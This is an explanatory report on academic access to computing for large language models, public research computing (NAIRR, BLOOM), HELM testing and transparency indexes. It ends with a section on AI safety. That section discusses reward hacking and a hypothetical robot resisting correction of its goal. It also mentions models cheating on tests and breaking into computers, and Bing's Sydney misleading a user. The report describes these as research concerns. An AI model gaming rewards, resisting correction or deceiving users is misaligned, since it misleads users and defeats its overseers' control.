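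EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX was only about a ninth of the size of GPT-3, and the group depended on companies for computing power. Google provided the chips for GPT-J, and cloud companies such as CoreWeave supported the group's work. Phang and colleagues also describe volunteers who lost interest or delivered late, and the risk that a richer laboratory would take an idea from the group's public discussions and publish it first. EleutherAI had shown that people outside the companies could learn to train large models, but it had not found a way to pay for the largest ones.

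### Measuring the gap

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) examined who published AI research, using 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. It treated 2012 as the turning point because that year a neural network trained on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for video games, unexpectedly won a major image recognition contest. It estimated what would have happened at ten AI conferences without the rise of deep learning by using a weighted combination of conferences in other areas of computer science, where deep learning had mattered less.

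| Group | Change in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| Technology companies in the Fortune Global 500 | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | +40 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5 |

The top universities gained almost as much as the companies, partly by working with them, while less prestigious institutions lost ground. Microsoft published more papers at leading AI conferences than all of America's historically Black and Hispanic-serving universities combined. Ahmed and Wahed blamed unequal access to computing power. An analysis of the papers' wording gave this some support, since the large companies wrote more about deep learning than universities did. But companies were also hiring researchers and collecting data, and the comparison with other conferences can't separate these possible causes.

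In 2023 the same two researchers and Neil Thompson of MIT published an article in *Science* on industry's growing share of AI research. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were in fact getting "priced out". About 21% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2004, and almost 70% did in 2020. Companies were hiring AI professors away from universities at eight times the 2006 rate. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. In 2021 its image recognition models had on average 29 times as many parameters as academic ones. Companies also collect data in the course of their business. In 2020, for example, people sent about 100 billion WhatsApp messages a day.

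Industry still builds nearly all the leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable AI models from 2025, of which 87 came from industry, five from companies and universities working together, and one from a university alone. The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand for advancing the state of the art, being historically significant or attracting many citations, so the count gives little information about who does other kinds of research. Openness has also continued to decline. Developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95 models and made it open source for four, whereas in 2020 the two groups were about equal.

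The Stanford report's prediction that rising costs would make it hard even for startups to compete with the largest technology companies has not held up. OpenAI released 19 of the notable models of 2025, more than Google's 12, although it needed billions of dollars from Microsoft and other investors to do so. The loss of staff to industry may also have slowed. According to a summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the number of new AI PhDs in the US and Canada rose 22% from 2022 to 2024, with the new graduates going into academia.

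The gap in computing power is still growing. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that the compute used to train notable models doubles about every five months, which would be about a 4,000-fold increase in five years. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined the hardware described in papers from three leading NLP conferences and found that the combined power of the median paper's GPUs grew about 14-fold between 2020 and 2025. The first figure measures all the computation in a training run and the second only the speed of the chips, but the difference in growth is far too large for that to explain.

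*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions about the computing power available to them. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The sample was small and recruited through social media and word of mouth, but four GPUs is also a common figure in published papers.

They then measured how long academic hardware would take to reproduce known models. EleutherAI had trained a model with one billion parameters in three days on 64 GPUs. Four Nvidia A100 GPUs, a type many academics use, would need 41 days to train the same model with standard software, or 18 days with the best combination of settings. A model with 6.9 billion parameters would take the same four GPUs 170 days.

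GPT-3 is beyond them. An A100 can do at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³, so four of them would need at least

3.1 × 10²³ ÷ (4 × 3.1 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds

or about eight years. A model at California's legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take them more than 2,500 years.

### How much research needs the largest models?

Bommasani had joined an attempt to copy GPT-3, but he told the Stanford podcast that only a few questions in NLP required training a massive model. One group had trained BERT, and thousands of papers had since used it. Potts added that pretrained models had made some research easier. Ten years earlier, he would have told a student with a new idea to find 10,000 training examples. Now a student who spoke Turkish could write a few hundred questions and test whether a model answered them.

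*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers on foundation models that eight leading conferences had accepted between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, and only about 13% of the papers were about pretraining. In a slightly larger set that included some rejected papers, 4,851 had a senior author from academia and 1,425 had one from industry. Universities were clearly able to do research on foundation models, even though they built few of them.

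Chen and colleagues tested whether papers that used more computing power had more influence. Their collection contained 13,921 papers, though only 38.5% gave both the type and the number of GPUs. From 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84% to 90% of the total computing capability each year but received 27% to 32% of the citations. A tenfold increase in capability was associated with a rise of about 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking. Hao and colleagues found a stronger link between computing power and citations, but they compared institutions, and rich institutions have other advantages, such as famous researchers.

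Researchers choose questions they have the resources to answer, and both studies miss the experiments that were never run, because those have no citations to count. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) found that 57.4% of the researchers who responded had been unable to run some experiments because they lacked computing power. Most academic questions may not need the largest models, but many needed more computing power than the researchers had.

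Khandelwal and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when few people can repeat a training run. OpenAI's CLIP was a great success in 2021, and researchers attributed much of that success to its training objective, which rewards a network for matching each picture to its own caption. More careful experiments about three years later showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought. In the meantime, the field may have neglected other designs that would have worked as well.

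Small models have also turned out to be more informative than the Stanford report suggested. Induction heads, which probably explain much of in-context learning, form in models with only two layers. Some experiments are practical only with small models, because they involve training the same network many times. The Mistral team released five models at each of two sizes, trained from different random seeds, and saved about 600 copies of each during training so that others could study how the models changed. *open-sci-ref-0.01* (Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues, 2025) provides models with 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters, trained on eight public datasets, as baselines for researchers testing a new dataset or training method.

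But a model with a billion parameters can't do a long programming job, so researchers can't use it to study how a more capable model would fail at one. Academics can study that without training a large model themselves if a company gives them access to its finished one. That access isn't enough to test changes to how the model is made. A researcher who thinks different training data would make a leading model less biased can try the idea on a small model, but usually only a company can afford to test it at full size.

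## What public computing did academics ask for, and what did they get?

In 2020 a group of American universities asked the federal government for shared computers that academics across the country could use for AI research. A government task force later put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. The program in late 2026 is far smaller and mostly distributes computing time supplied by other agencies and companies. European governments were more willing to buy large machines, and in 2022 volunteers used one of them to train a model the size of GPT-3.

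### The National Research Cloud

The 2021 Stanford report suggested that governments could narrow academia's gap with industry by paying for shared infrastructure, as they had for the Hubble Space Telescope. Stanford HAI's co-directors, John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, had already called in March 2020 for a National Research Cloud, which would give academics affordable access to powerful computers and government data. In Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020), they pointed out that Google had used nearly $1.5 million worth of computing to train one chatbot. They thought researchers with access to Medicare records might find ways to improve Americans' health at lower cost. Etchemendy told Axios (*Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research*, 2020) that people at a college in a state like Kansas had no way to do this kind of work.

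The leaders of 22 universities signed a letter of support, which Stanford delayed because of the pandemic. Amazon's cloud division, Google and Mozilla also backed a bill to set up a task force, according to VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020). Congress passed the bill that December. The task force was to plan a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would offer researchers and students computing power, datasets, teaching materials and technical help in one place.

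Stanford's own plan, *Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021), proposed that anyone allowed to lead research projects at an American university should get a basic amount of computing without competing for it. Those who needed more would apply for it. Canada already had a similar system, and most Canadian research groups found the basic amount sufficient.

The paper disclosed that Stanford had lobbied for the law and that Russell Wald, a co-author, had built the coalition behind it. Li served on the task force. Stanford HAI received money and cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, some of which stood to sell services to the new program.

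### Renting or building

The government could rent computers from commercial clouds or build its own. Cloud companies give customers access to their data centers over the internet and charge for the time used. Researchers could start working on a commercial cloud almost at once, with software that many of them already knew. A public machine would take about two years to build and would cost much the same whether it was busy or idle.

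But research computers are seldom idle for long, and this makes owning them much cheaper. Ho and colleagues compared Amazon's cloud with Summit, an IBM supercomputer at a national laboratory in Tennessee whose hardware had cost $200 million. Over five years of constant use, they estimated, the cloud would cost 7.5 times as much. That figure already included a 10% discount, which a large university had negotiated. At full price the cloud would cost 7.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 8.3 times as much, so to match Summit the government would need a discount of

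1 − 1/8.3 = 88%

Even if researchers' demand rose and fell sharply, the cloud would cost 2.8 times as much.

The estimate was rough, since it ignored price changes over the five years and may have missed some of the costs of running a public machine. Universities that had made their own comparisons all found that renting cost more, though by varying amounts. Indiana University estimated that renting would cost about two and a half times as much as its own supercomputer, while Virginia Tech estimated that five years of computing would cost $15.5 million on its own machines and $136.3 million on Amazon's. People who run university computer centers have some reason to favor such findings, but the differences are very large.

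Ho and colleagues recommended renting at first while testing a public machine. Etchemendy, who reviewed their plan, had told the journal *Science* that a supercomputer center would be "a huge mistake" because it would be obsolete within a few years. The US Department of Energy does usually replace its supercomputers after about seven years, but in the Stanford comparison the public machine was already far cheaper after five.

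In January 2023, the NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* proposed a network of at least 18 providers, some public and some commercial. At least one would have a machine that could train models with a trillion parameters. Of the proposed $2.6 billion, $2.25 billion would pay for computers, data and other resources. To keep the equipment up to date, the government would spend $750 million on new resources every two years and replace each resource after six years. A separate organization would run the network for about $60 million a year. The task force also wanted to admit small businesses and nonprofits, whereas Ho and colleagues had planned mainly for universities.

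The finished network would give 150,000 people 1,000 hours each on a computer with four GPUs. That is about 42 days of continuous use, enough for one of the billion-parameter training runs that Khandelwal and colleagues timed. Alternatively, it could serve 75,000 people in this way and leave room for up to 120 teams a year to work on problems the size of GPT-3. If each of those problems amounts to one training run, the whole network could manage 240 a year, or

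240 × 3.1 × 10²³ ≈ 7.4 × 10²⁵ operations

This total is about three-quarters of California's threshold for a single frontier model. Newer chips would have raised the total, but the plan still would not have let universities keep up with the largest companies. It would have helped the much larger number of academics who had a few GPUs or none.

### Would public money strengthen the companies?

In October 2021 the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research organizations that study the social effects of technology, urged the task force to recommend against shared infrastructure altogether. They argued that for years to come only the large technology companies could supply the infrastructure and the software that shapes how people do AI research. They expected public money meant to loosen the companies' control to increase it instead, making the companies harder to regulate.

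Meredith Whittaker, who signed the comment for AI Now, argued in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that the celebrated advances of the previous decade owed more to the companies' data and computing power than to scientific breakthroughs. She worried that university computer scientists who want to do prestigious work therefore have to ask questions that suit very large models, often with a company's help, and may hesitate to criticize that company.

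Ho and colleagues cited research finding that AI work in companies covered a narrower range of topics than work in universities. A shortage of computing power also limits which questions academics can study. Public computing could free them from a company's priorities, as long as that company does not own the computers.

AI Now and Data & Society also asked whether the money could do more good elsewhere. They wanted the government to support law, anthropology and history, fund scholarships for underrepresented students, and give the communities that AI harms most a say in its design and use. Emily Bender, too, wanted the money to go to other disciplines. A historian or legal scholar costs far less to support than a supercomputer, so even a small part of the task force's budget would have paid for a lot of this work.

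They also wanted the government to pause the plan until it could share its data while protecting privacy. They objected to the argument that America needed public computing to beat China because, in their view, it made any regulation of American companies look like help for China.

Ho and colleagues had heard from both organizations before publishing. Brittany Smith of Data & Society, who later signed the comment, attended a feedback session in August 2021, as did someone from AI Now who asked not to be named. Ho and colleagues conceded that a National Research Cloud would not stop power from concentrating in the technology industry, and said that antitrust law was a separate matter. They added that a public system would still depend on the industry, because the government would have to buy the hardware from a few large suppliers. It could, they said, let more people examine large models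 for bias and privacy violations. They advised starting with low-risk data, such as satellite images. The task force later proposed keeping sensitive data in a separate, more secure part of the network.

These replies are convincing on privacy, but they do not remove the worry about dependence. A company that rents out a whole computing system can change its prices and choose which tools to offer, so it has more control over the research than a company that sells chips to a public laboratory. The objection is stronger against renting a system than against building one. AI Now and Data & Society treated the two alike because they saw "no plausible path" to a resource independent of the industry's platforms.

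### BLOOM, a large model from a public machine

Nine months later, in July 2022, the BigScience project released BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, one billion more than GPT-3. BigScience trained it on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. More than 1,000 researchers from dozens of countries took part, most as volunteers, and Hugging Face coordinated the work.

The training used 384 GPUs for almost four months, or about 1.08 million GPU-hours. French public bodies provided the computing time, worth an estimated €3 million. BLOOM learned from 366 billion tokens, so by the usual rule of thumb its training took

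6 × (176 × 10⁹) × (366 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ operations

or slightly more than GPT-3's. Because most French electricity is nuclear, the power for this run caused only about 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate of 552 tonnes for GPT-3.

BigScience showed that a public institution could provide enough computing for a very large model, and much sooner than AI Now and Data & Society had thought possible. But it still depended on industry. The chips came from Nvidia, much of the training software came from Nvidia and Microsoft, and Hugging Face is a company, though a much smaller one. BLOOM was weaker than GPT-3 in English. The French grant paid for one model, while the leading companies kept training larger ones.

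BigScience tried to share decisions that a company would have made alone. Working groups wrote an ethical charter and chose the data. About 62% of the training text came from sources that participants had selected and documented, and the rest came from a web crawl. BLOOM's license forbids certain uses, including giving medical advice. The project thus followed some of the advice in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", although it built the kind of very large model that the paper had questioned.

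Relying on volunteers to govern BigScience, the project that built BLOOM, had some limits. The participants began with a list of widely spoken languages, and any three people fluent in another could add it if they agreed to help choose and process the text. BLOOM was therefore trained on Wolof and Yoruba but not on German, Japanese or Russian. Some of the included languages had little text, and those of sub-Saharan Africa together made up far less than 1% of the total. The project also designed an international network of organizations to hold data on behalf of the people with rights to it, but had built only part of the network when training began.

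Hugging Face wanted the United States to offer public computing as well. In June 2022, the month before BLOOM's release, it strongly supported the NAIRR in its *Comments on U.S. National AI Research Resource Interim Report* and asked for technical and ethical experts as advisers. The task force's final plan included one advisory board for technology and another for ethics.

### What American researchers have now

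Congress did not fund the $2.6 billion plan. The CREATE AI Act, a bill to establish the NAIRR by law, expired with the Congress that ended in January 2025, and its sponsors reintroduced it that year. Meanwhile, the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds much of the basic research at American universities, had started a pilot with existing resources.

The pilot opened in January 2024 with help from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Government Executive (2026). CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center* reports that the pilot had served more than 400 research teams, with support from 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners. The task force had wanted its network to be able to serve 50,000 people when it opened.

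The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but NSF is now turning it into a permanent program. On September 1, 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that NSF would give it $35 million over five years to run the NAIRR (Bruch, 2026). That is $7 million a year, about an eighth of what the task force had proposed for running it. According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the award can't pay for research or new infrastructure.

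NSF also pays for academic supercomputers through other programs, and some of them provide time to NAIRR users. In August 2026 it announced a $100 million program for regional computing hubs, starting with ten (Bennet 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). That would be an average of $10 million each. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* warns that the number of researchers who need such facilities and the cost of the hardware are both rising faster than public investment.

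The NAIRR therefore depends heavily on what other agencies and companies choose to contribute. This is partly what AI Now and Data & Society feared, but they expected the government to pay the companies too much. Instead, it has spent so little that researchers rely on the companies' donations.

### Britain, Europe and the size of a frontier model

Britain and the European Union have bought larger machines for the purpose. Isambard-AI, which opened fully in Bristol in July 2025, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips and is part of the national AI Research Resource. The British government plans to make its public computing for AI twenty times as powerful by 2030. In September 2025 Germany inaugurated JUPITER, a European supercomputer with about 24,000 chips of the same type. By October 2025 the EU had also selected 19 "AI factories", which offer computing time and technical help to companies as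 well as researchers.

The table gives rough estimates of how long each resource would take to train one model at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations if the resource were used for nothing else. The estimates for the machines assume their chips run at 40% of maximum speed, which is realistic for a large training run. The NAIRR estimate uses the task force's planned capacity.

| Resource | Size | Time to train one model with 10²⁶ operations |
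|---|---|---|
| The part of Jean Zay that trained BLOOM | 384 GPUs | 66 years |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 chips | 17 months |
| NAIRR as planned in 2023 | 150,000 users | 16 months |
| JUPITER | About 24,000 chips | 4 months |

In practice nobody could reserve a whole national machine for so long, because hundreds of other research groups need it. The leading companies have clusters of more than 100,000 chips and can devote most of one to a single model. The EU hopes to get closer to that scale with "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for them in February 2025, but they are meant for industry as well as science.

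The best public machines are now more than powerful enough to train the models that academics could not build in 2021. On the same assumptions, Isambard-AI could repeat BLOOM's four-month training run in about two days, and JUPITER could do it in half a day.

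## Did the center change how models are tested, released and documented?

Academics who can't train the largest models depend on companies for access to them. The Stanford center proposed a neutral board to give researchers early access, but nobody seems to have set one up. Its public tests of language models were more successful. Its index of how much companies disclose was also more successful at first, but in 2025 most of the companies scored the year before got lower marks, and fewer companies agreed to take part.

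### Staged release and a neutral board

The 2021 report by Bommasani and colleagues used GPT-2 as its main example of cautious release. OpenAI had published the model in stages to allow time for testing, starting with a small version of 124 million parameters. Bommasani and colleagues noted that the tests had found only some of GPT-2's abilities and flaws.

The report argued that independent auditors would find more problems, and that companies should let them see the training data and the model's gradients. Gradients show how small changes to a model's input or parameters would alter its output, which can help a researcher trace the cause of a failure. But a developer choosing its own auditors might pick its friends, and auditors might keep quiet about bad results for fear of losing access. The report therefore suggested that a neutral "staged release board", or federal auditors, oversee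 the process.

The report concluded that releasing models does more good than harm. It left out harm by governments and other well-funded groups, because they could build similar models themselves, and counted only what people without such resources might do, such as spam, fake reviews and cheating on tests. This was reasonable for the models of 2021, but it would not hold for a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Stanford HAI (2024) later urged the US government to judge open models by their "marginal risk", meaning how much they add to the risk from closed models and older tools such as search engines.

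Girish Sastry, an AI policy researcher, argued in a 2021 commentary that release is not a yes-or-no choice and that there might be "a vast and underexplored design space of release options." In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (May 2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues used four questions about giving outside researchers access to divide up those options.

The first question was what to release. Some assets let people use an existing model. A developer can run a test for a researcher, let the researcher send the model prompts over the internet, or hand over the parameters. Access over the internet lets the developer watch for misuse and cut people off, but a researcher who wants to invent a new fine-tuning method needs the parameters. Other assets, such as code, training data and computing time, help people understand how a model was made or build a new one.

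The developer also has to decide who gets access (trusted colleagues, approved applicants or everyone) and when. Liang and colleagues wanted developers to base each expansion of access on safety tests and on whether there had been enough time to study the model. Their last question was how to release a model, and they wanted developers to maintain it afterward as they would software, with a public way to report faults and a warning to users before any change.

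Liang and colleagues proposed a review board to consider requests case by case, hoping that general norms would grow out of many individual decisions. A developer would announce which models were available, and a researcher would submit a two- or three-page proposal explaining what access was needed and how to manage the risks. At least three reviewers, including one from the developer, would assess it. The board would then make a recommendation, and the developer would decide.

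The board proposed in 2022 was weaker than the one in the 2021 report, which would have decided for itself who got early access. Developers could overrule the 2022 board and risk only bad publicity, or they could decline to join. Soon after the proposal, the center was concentrating on tests of models, according to Stanford HAI's *Percy Liang on the Center for Research on Foundation Models*. The center appointed a board in 2023, but its job was to advise on a transparency index, according to Stanford HAI's *CRFM Names Advisory Board for the Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) found that no organization was setting standards for responsible release.

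Staged release did become common, in a looser form. *Staged release*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that OpenAI published weaker versions of GPT-2 before the full one, whereas companies now generally offer a new model to a few people first and then to more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that seven of 13 companies described their stages of release, and only five named the outside groups they had hired to assess risks. The center deserves little credit for staged release, because OpenAI started the practice before the center existed.

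No neutral party has taken charge of early access either. According to press reports quoted in *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, OpenAI planned in 2026 to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of business customers, at the Trump administration's request. Companies and some officials still disagree about whether to release model parameters at all. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a July letter in which 235 companies defended open models.

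### HELM

Before November 2022, developers mostly chose their own tests, which made their models hard to compare. For example, the papers that introduced Google's T5 and one of Anthropic's early models had no test datasets in common. That month, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) put 30 models from 12 organizations through the same tests in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM).

HELM's tests form a grid. Each row is a "scenario", a combination of task, subject and language, such as judging whether an English film review is favorable. Each column is a quality a user might care about.

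| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often does the model label a review correctly? |
| Calibration | When it is 80% confident, is it right about 80% of the time? |
| Robustness | Does it still work if the review contains typing mistakes? |
| Fairness | Does it still work if the review is in another dialect? |
| Bias | Does text that the model writes neglect some groups or stereotype them? |
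| Toxicity | Does it write abusive text? |
| Efficiency | How much time and computing power does it need? |

The 16 core scenarios and seven measures make 112 combinations, and the researchers covered 98 of them (87.5%). They also ran 26 more scenarios on particular subjects, such as reasoning, disinformation and the copying of copyrighted books.

Across all the models, accuracy correlated closely with robustness and fairness, but there were large exceptions, so testing accuracy alone was not enough. A model from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion parameters had the third-best score on questions about stories, 72.6%, but its score fell to 38.9% when the researchers made small changes to the text, such as adding typos. On a test of social bias, the three most accurate models were the only ones whose answers to ambiguous questions leaned toward common prejudices.

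Earlier researchers had tested the average model on 17.9% of HELM's 16 core scenarios, and HELM raised this to 96.0%. The tests cost $38,001 in fees to companies and used about 19,500 GPU-hours, so a university could afford to test models that it could never have trained. Three of the 30 models were closed to the public. Stanford could test them only because their developers cooperated, and no review board was involved.

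Testing every model under the same conditions is not always fair, however. Meta's OPT scored 79.1% on a test of common sense when the researchers showed it each possible answer separately, but only 30.2%, little better than guessing, when they listed the answers together as in an exam. Some models may also have seen the test questions in training, which Liang and colleagues often could not check. The core scenarios were all in English.

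Other researchers have made good use of HELM. Kim and colleagues, for example, used its records to study shared errors. The companies' own reports are still hard to check. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of 13 companies published test results for their main model in 2025, but only IBM and AI21 Labs supplied the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat the tests. None of the companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions.

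### Mapping the ecosystem

In March 2023 the center introduced a public map of how datasets, models and applications depend on one another, described in *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023). It covered 64 datasets, 128 models and 70 applications from 63 organizations, with 356 links between them, such as Bing's reliance on GPT-4. If someone found a flaw in a model, the map could help identify the products that might share it. Toups and colleagues lacked this kind of information when they tried to explain why commercial systems fail the same people.

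The center hoped that a community of users would maintain the map, and Stanford HAI (2023) urged the US government to invest in monitoring AI supply chains. But outsiders can map only the links they know about, and in 2025 companies earned 29% of the available points for disclosing who used their models and in which products.

### Scoring what companies disclose

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data, hardware and amount of compute from its March 2023 report on the model. Stanford HAI's *AI Spring?* treated this as the clearest example of a wider trend toward secrecy. That October the center and researchers at MIT and Princeton published *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, hoping it would encourage developers to share more.

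The index consists of 100 questions, called indicators, about how a company made its main model, what the model is like, and how people use it. One is whether the company discloses the compute used in the final training run. A company earns one point for each satisfactory answer. It gets the compute point for stating the amount, however large, so a high score doesn't mean the company behaves well.

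Two researchers independently score every indicator. In 2025 they agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the other cases by discussion. The companies can then dispute their scores or supply more information, which raised the 2025 scores by almost ten points on average.

| Edition | Companies | Who gathered the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
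| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | The companies (7) or the researchers (6) | 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 is the best evidence that the index changed what companies did. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, but the researchers asked companies to report on themselves. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and several disclosed for the first time how much compute they had used. According to Wan and colleagues, the first index also influenced the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress.

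The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) acknowledges, the criteria had changed. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and many of the rest became stricter. For instance, a company could once earn a point for vaguely describing what its model could do, but now it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

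The set of companies had also changed. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) all scored 32 or less. Based on their published scores, the nine companies in both editions fell from an average of about 55 to 49. Most of the 17-point drop therefore came from scoring different companies, and the stricter questions may explain part of the rest.

Some companies became more secretive. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft as the provider of its computing power, and AI21 Labs said that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens. Neither company disclosed the same information about its 2025 model. Google said that exact compute figures could help competitors work out its methods. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

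There were exceptions. IBM's score rose from 64 to 95, and the company published an estimate that its model had cost about $10 million to build. Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their models' parameters from theft, some for the first time because the index included a question about it.

### Does the index mismeasure openness?

The first edition drew sharp criticism within the month. Lambert (2023), writing with Stella Biderman and two others, argued in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* that the index measured how well a company documents a commercial product. AI researchers usually call a project transparent if they can get its model, data and test procedures. By the critics' count, a project that concentrated on releasing these could score as low as 30. GPT-4 earned half the points for methods and basic properties, although OpenAI had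 revealed practically nothing about how it was built.

Their main example was BLOOM-Z, a fine-tuned version of BigScience's BLOOM. It lost points because Hugging Face did not report how many people the model affected. Hugging Face could not have known, since anyone could download BLOOM-Z and run it privately. BLOOM-Z also lost points for not disclosing who owned the computers used to train it, although the project's paper included this information. The critics rescored it at 87, when the highest score in the index that year was 54. All four critics had worked on the project or belonged to institutions that took part, but these particular complaints are easy to check and look justified.

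They also warned that companies would try to raise their scores by hiring people to write documents of little value. They pointed out that a gun company does not become more transparent by handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries.

The index team does not seem to have published a direct reply to the criticism, but it has changed the index in ways that address some of it. Later editions leave out nonprofit and academic developers. The 2025 edition gives credit for a reproducible test only if the company publishes the code and prompts. Lambert was among the outside experts who reviewed the new indicators. Stanford HAI now distinguishes an open model, whose parameters anyone can download, from a transparent company, which discloses a lot about its practices.

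This distinction is useful, but the single score can still mislead a researcher. In 2025 Anthropic scored 46 and DeepSeek 32, yet a researcher could download DeepSeek's model and examine its parameters, but could use Anthropic's only over the internet. Downloading a model does not, however, show what data went into it or who uses it. *Beyond Release* (2025) adds that people also need suitable computers and technical skill to use a downloaded model.

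The prediction that companies could raise their scores with paperwork was partly right. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 scored 54 on average, compared with 25 for those whose reports the researchers had to write. However, the companies that chose to write reports may already have been more open. Critics also expected large companies to benefit most, but apart from IBM they did not. Two much smaller companies, Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), scored well above Google (41) and OpenAI (35).

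Lambert and his co-authors thought Stanford would do more good by working with open developers than by writing long papers about transparency. Liang has since moved in that direction with Marin, a project that trains language models in public. Its participants describe their experiments online before running them, and share the code, data and results, including failures. This lets outsiders follow the choices that go into a model, which they could not fully learn from a company's disclosures or the finished parameters. Marin's models are much smaller than the leading companies' largest ones, so studying the largest models still requires the companies' permission.

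## What did the report say about AI safety and alignment?

Most of the center's later work on testing and disclosure concerned models that already existed. The 2021 report also had a section, by Alex Tamkin, Geoff Keeling, Jack Ryan and Sydney von Arx, on what far more capable models might do. It fills four of the roughly 160 pages before the references in Bommasani and colleagues' report, a little less than the average for the report's 26 sections.

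The four authors thought that the models of the time might be far from causing a catastrophe, but that their generality made them worth studying for AI safety. In October, Jacob Steinhardt replied that the report had identified the right themes but had not followed them through to their consequences. By 2026, AI models had cheated on government tests and broken into real organizations' computers. Both texts had warned of similar misbehavior, though neither described exactly what happened.

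### Rewards and how they fail

The report's section on AI safety begins with the field's older concerns about systems that might match or outperform people at most mental work. It describes the risks from such systems as more speculative than misuse or security flaws, but far greater, on the scale of a nuclear war or rapid ecological collapse. It adds that people can study these risks without believing that anyone should, or even can, build such a system.

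For a decade, most AI safety and alignment research had dealt with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to take those that earn a higher numerical reward. The designer has to choose a reward that represents what people value, but it is usually only a rough approximation because people value different things and much of what they value is hard to express as a number.

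This makes reward hacking possible, in which a system scores well in ways that nobody wanted. Bommasani and colleagues cite a program for landing aircraft that earned a perfect score in a simulator by applying very large forces, which exploited a flaw in the simulator. The same method would not work in a real plane.

Reward hacking would be less serious if designers could always correct a bad reward later. Researchers call a system corrigible if people can correct errors in its design while it is running. Corrigibility is hard to achieve. Suppose a warehouse robot earns one point for every box it ships and ships 100 an hour. After a near accident, the manager wants to change its goal so that it works more carefully and ships 60 an hour. The change would lose the robot 40 points an hour under its present goal. A robot that could plan well enough would therefore have a reason to prevent the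 change, even if its goal did not include its own survival.

### Goals learned from human data

Foundation models did not fit this picture well, because developers trained most of them to predict text rather than to earn rewards. The four authors argued that such models might pursue goals anyway. People often write to achieve something, such as winning an argument, and a model that predicts persuasive text well may acquire a general ability to reason and persuade. Similarly, a robot that learns by imitating videos of people might try to knock out its operator if the videos include boxing matches.

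A developer can also prompt a predictive model for successful behavior. The Decision Transformer, one design that the section mentions, learns from records of past behavior, each labeled with the total reward that followed. When a user enters a high reward, the model produces the kind of behavior that usually preceded high rewards in those records. If the reward was a poor measure of success, this can lead to reward hacking again.

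The four concluded that researchers would have to rethink what ideas like corrigibility mean for foundation models, but they did not attempt this themselves. The task is hard because it isn't obvious which goal a developer would be correcting in a language model. The warehouse robot has one goal that it might protect, while a language model can write as a cautious lawyer in one conversation and a ruthless salesman in the next.

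An early public example came from Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. Steinhardt's 2023 post *Emergent deception and emergent optimization* describes how it tried to convince a user that the year was 2022. It suggested that the user's phone was faulty, claimed to have reliable sources and accused the user of wasting its time. Sydney behaved as if it had a goal, at least for the length of a conversation, although it seems unlikely that anyone trained it to win that argument.

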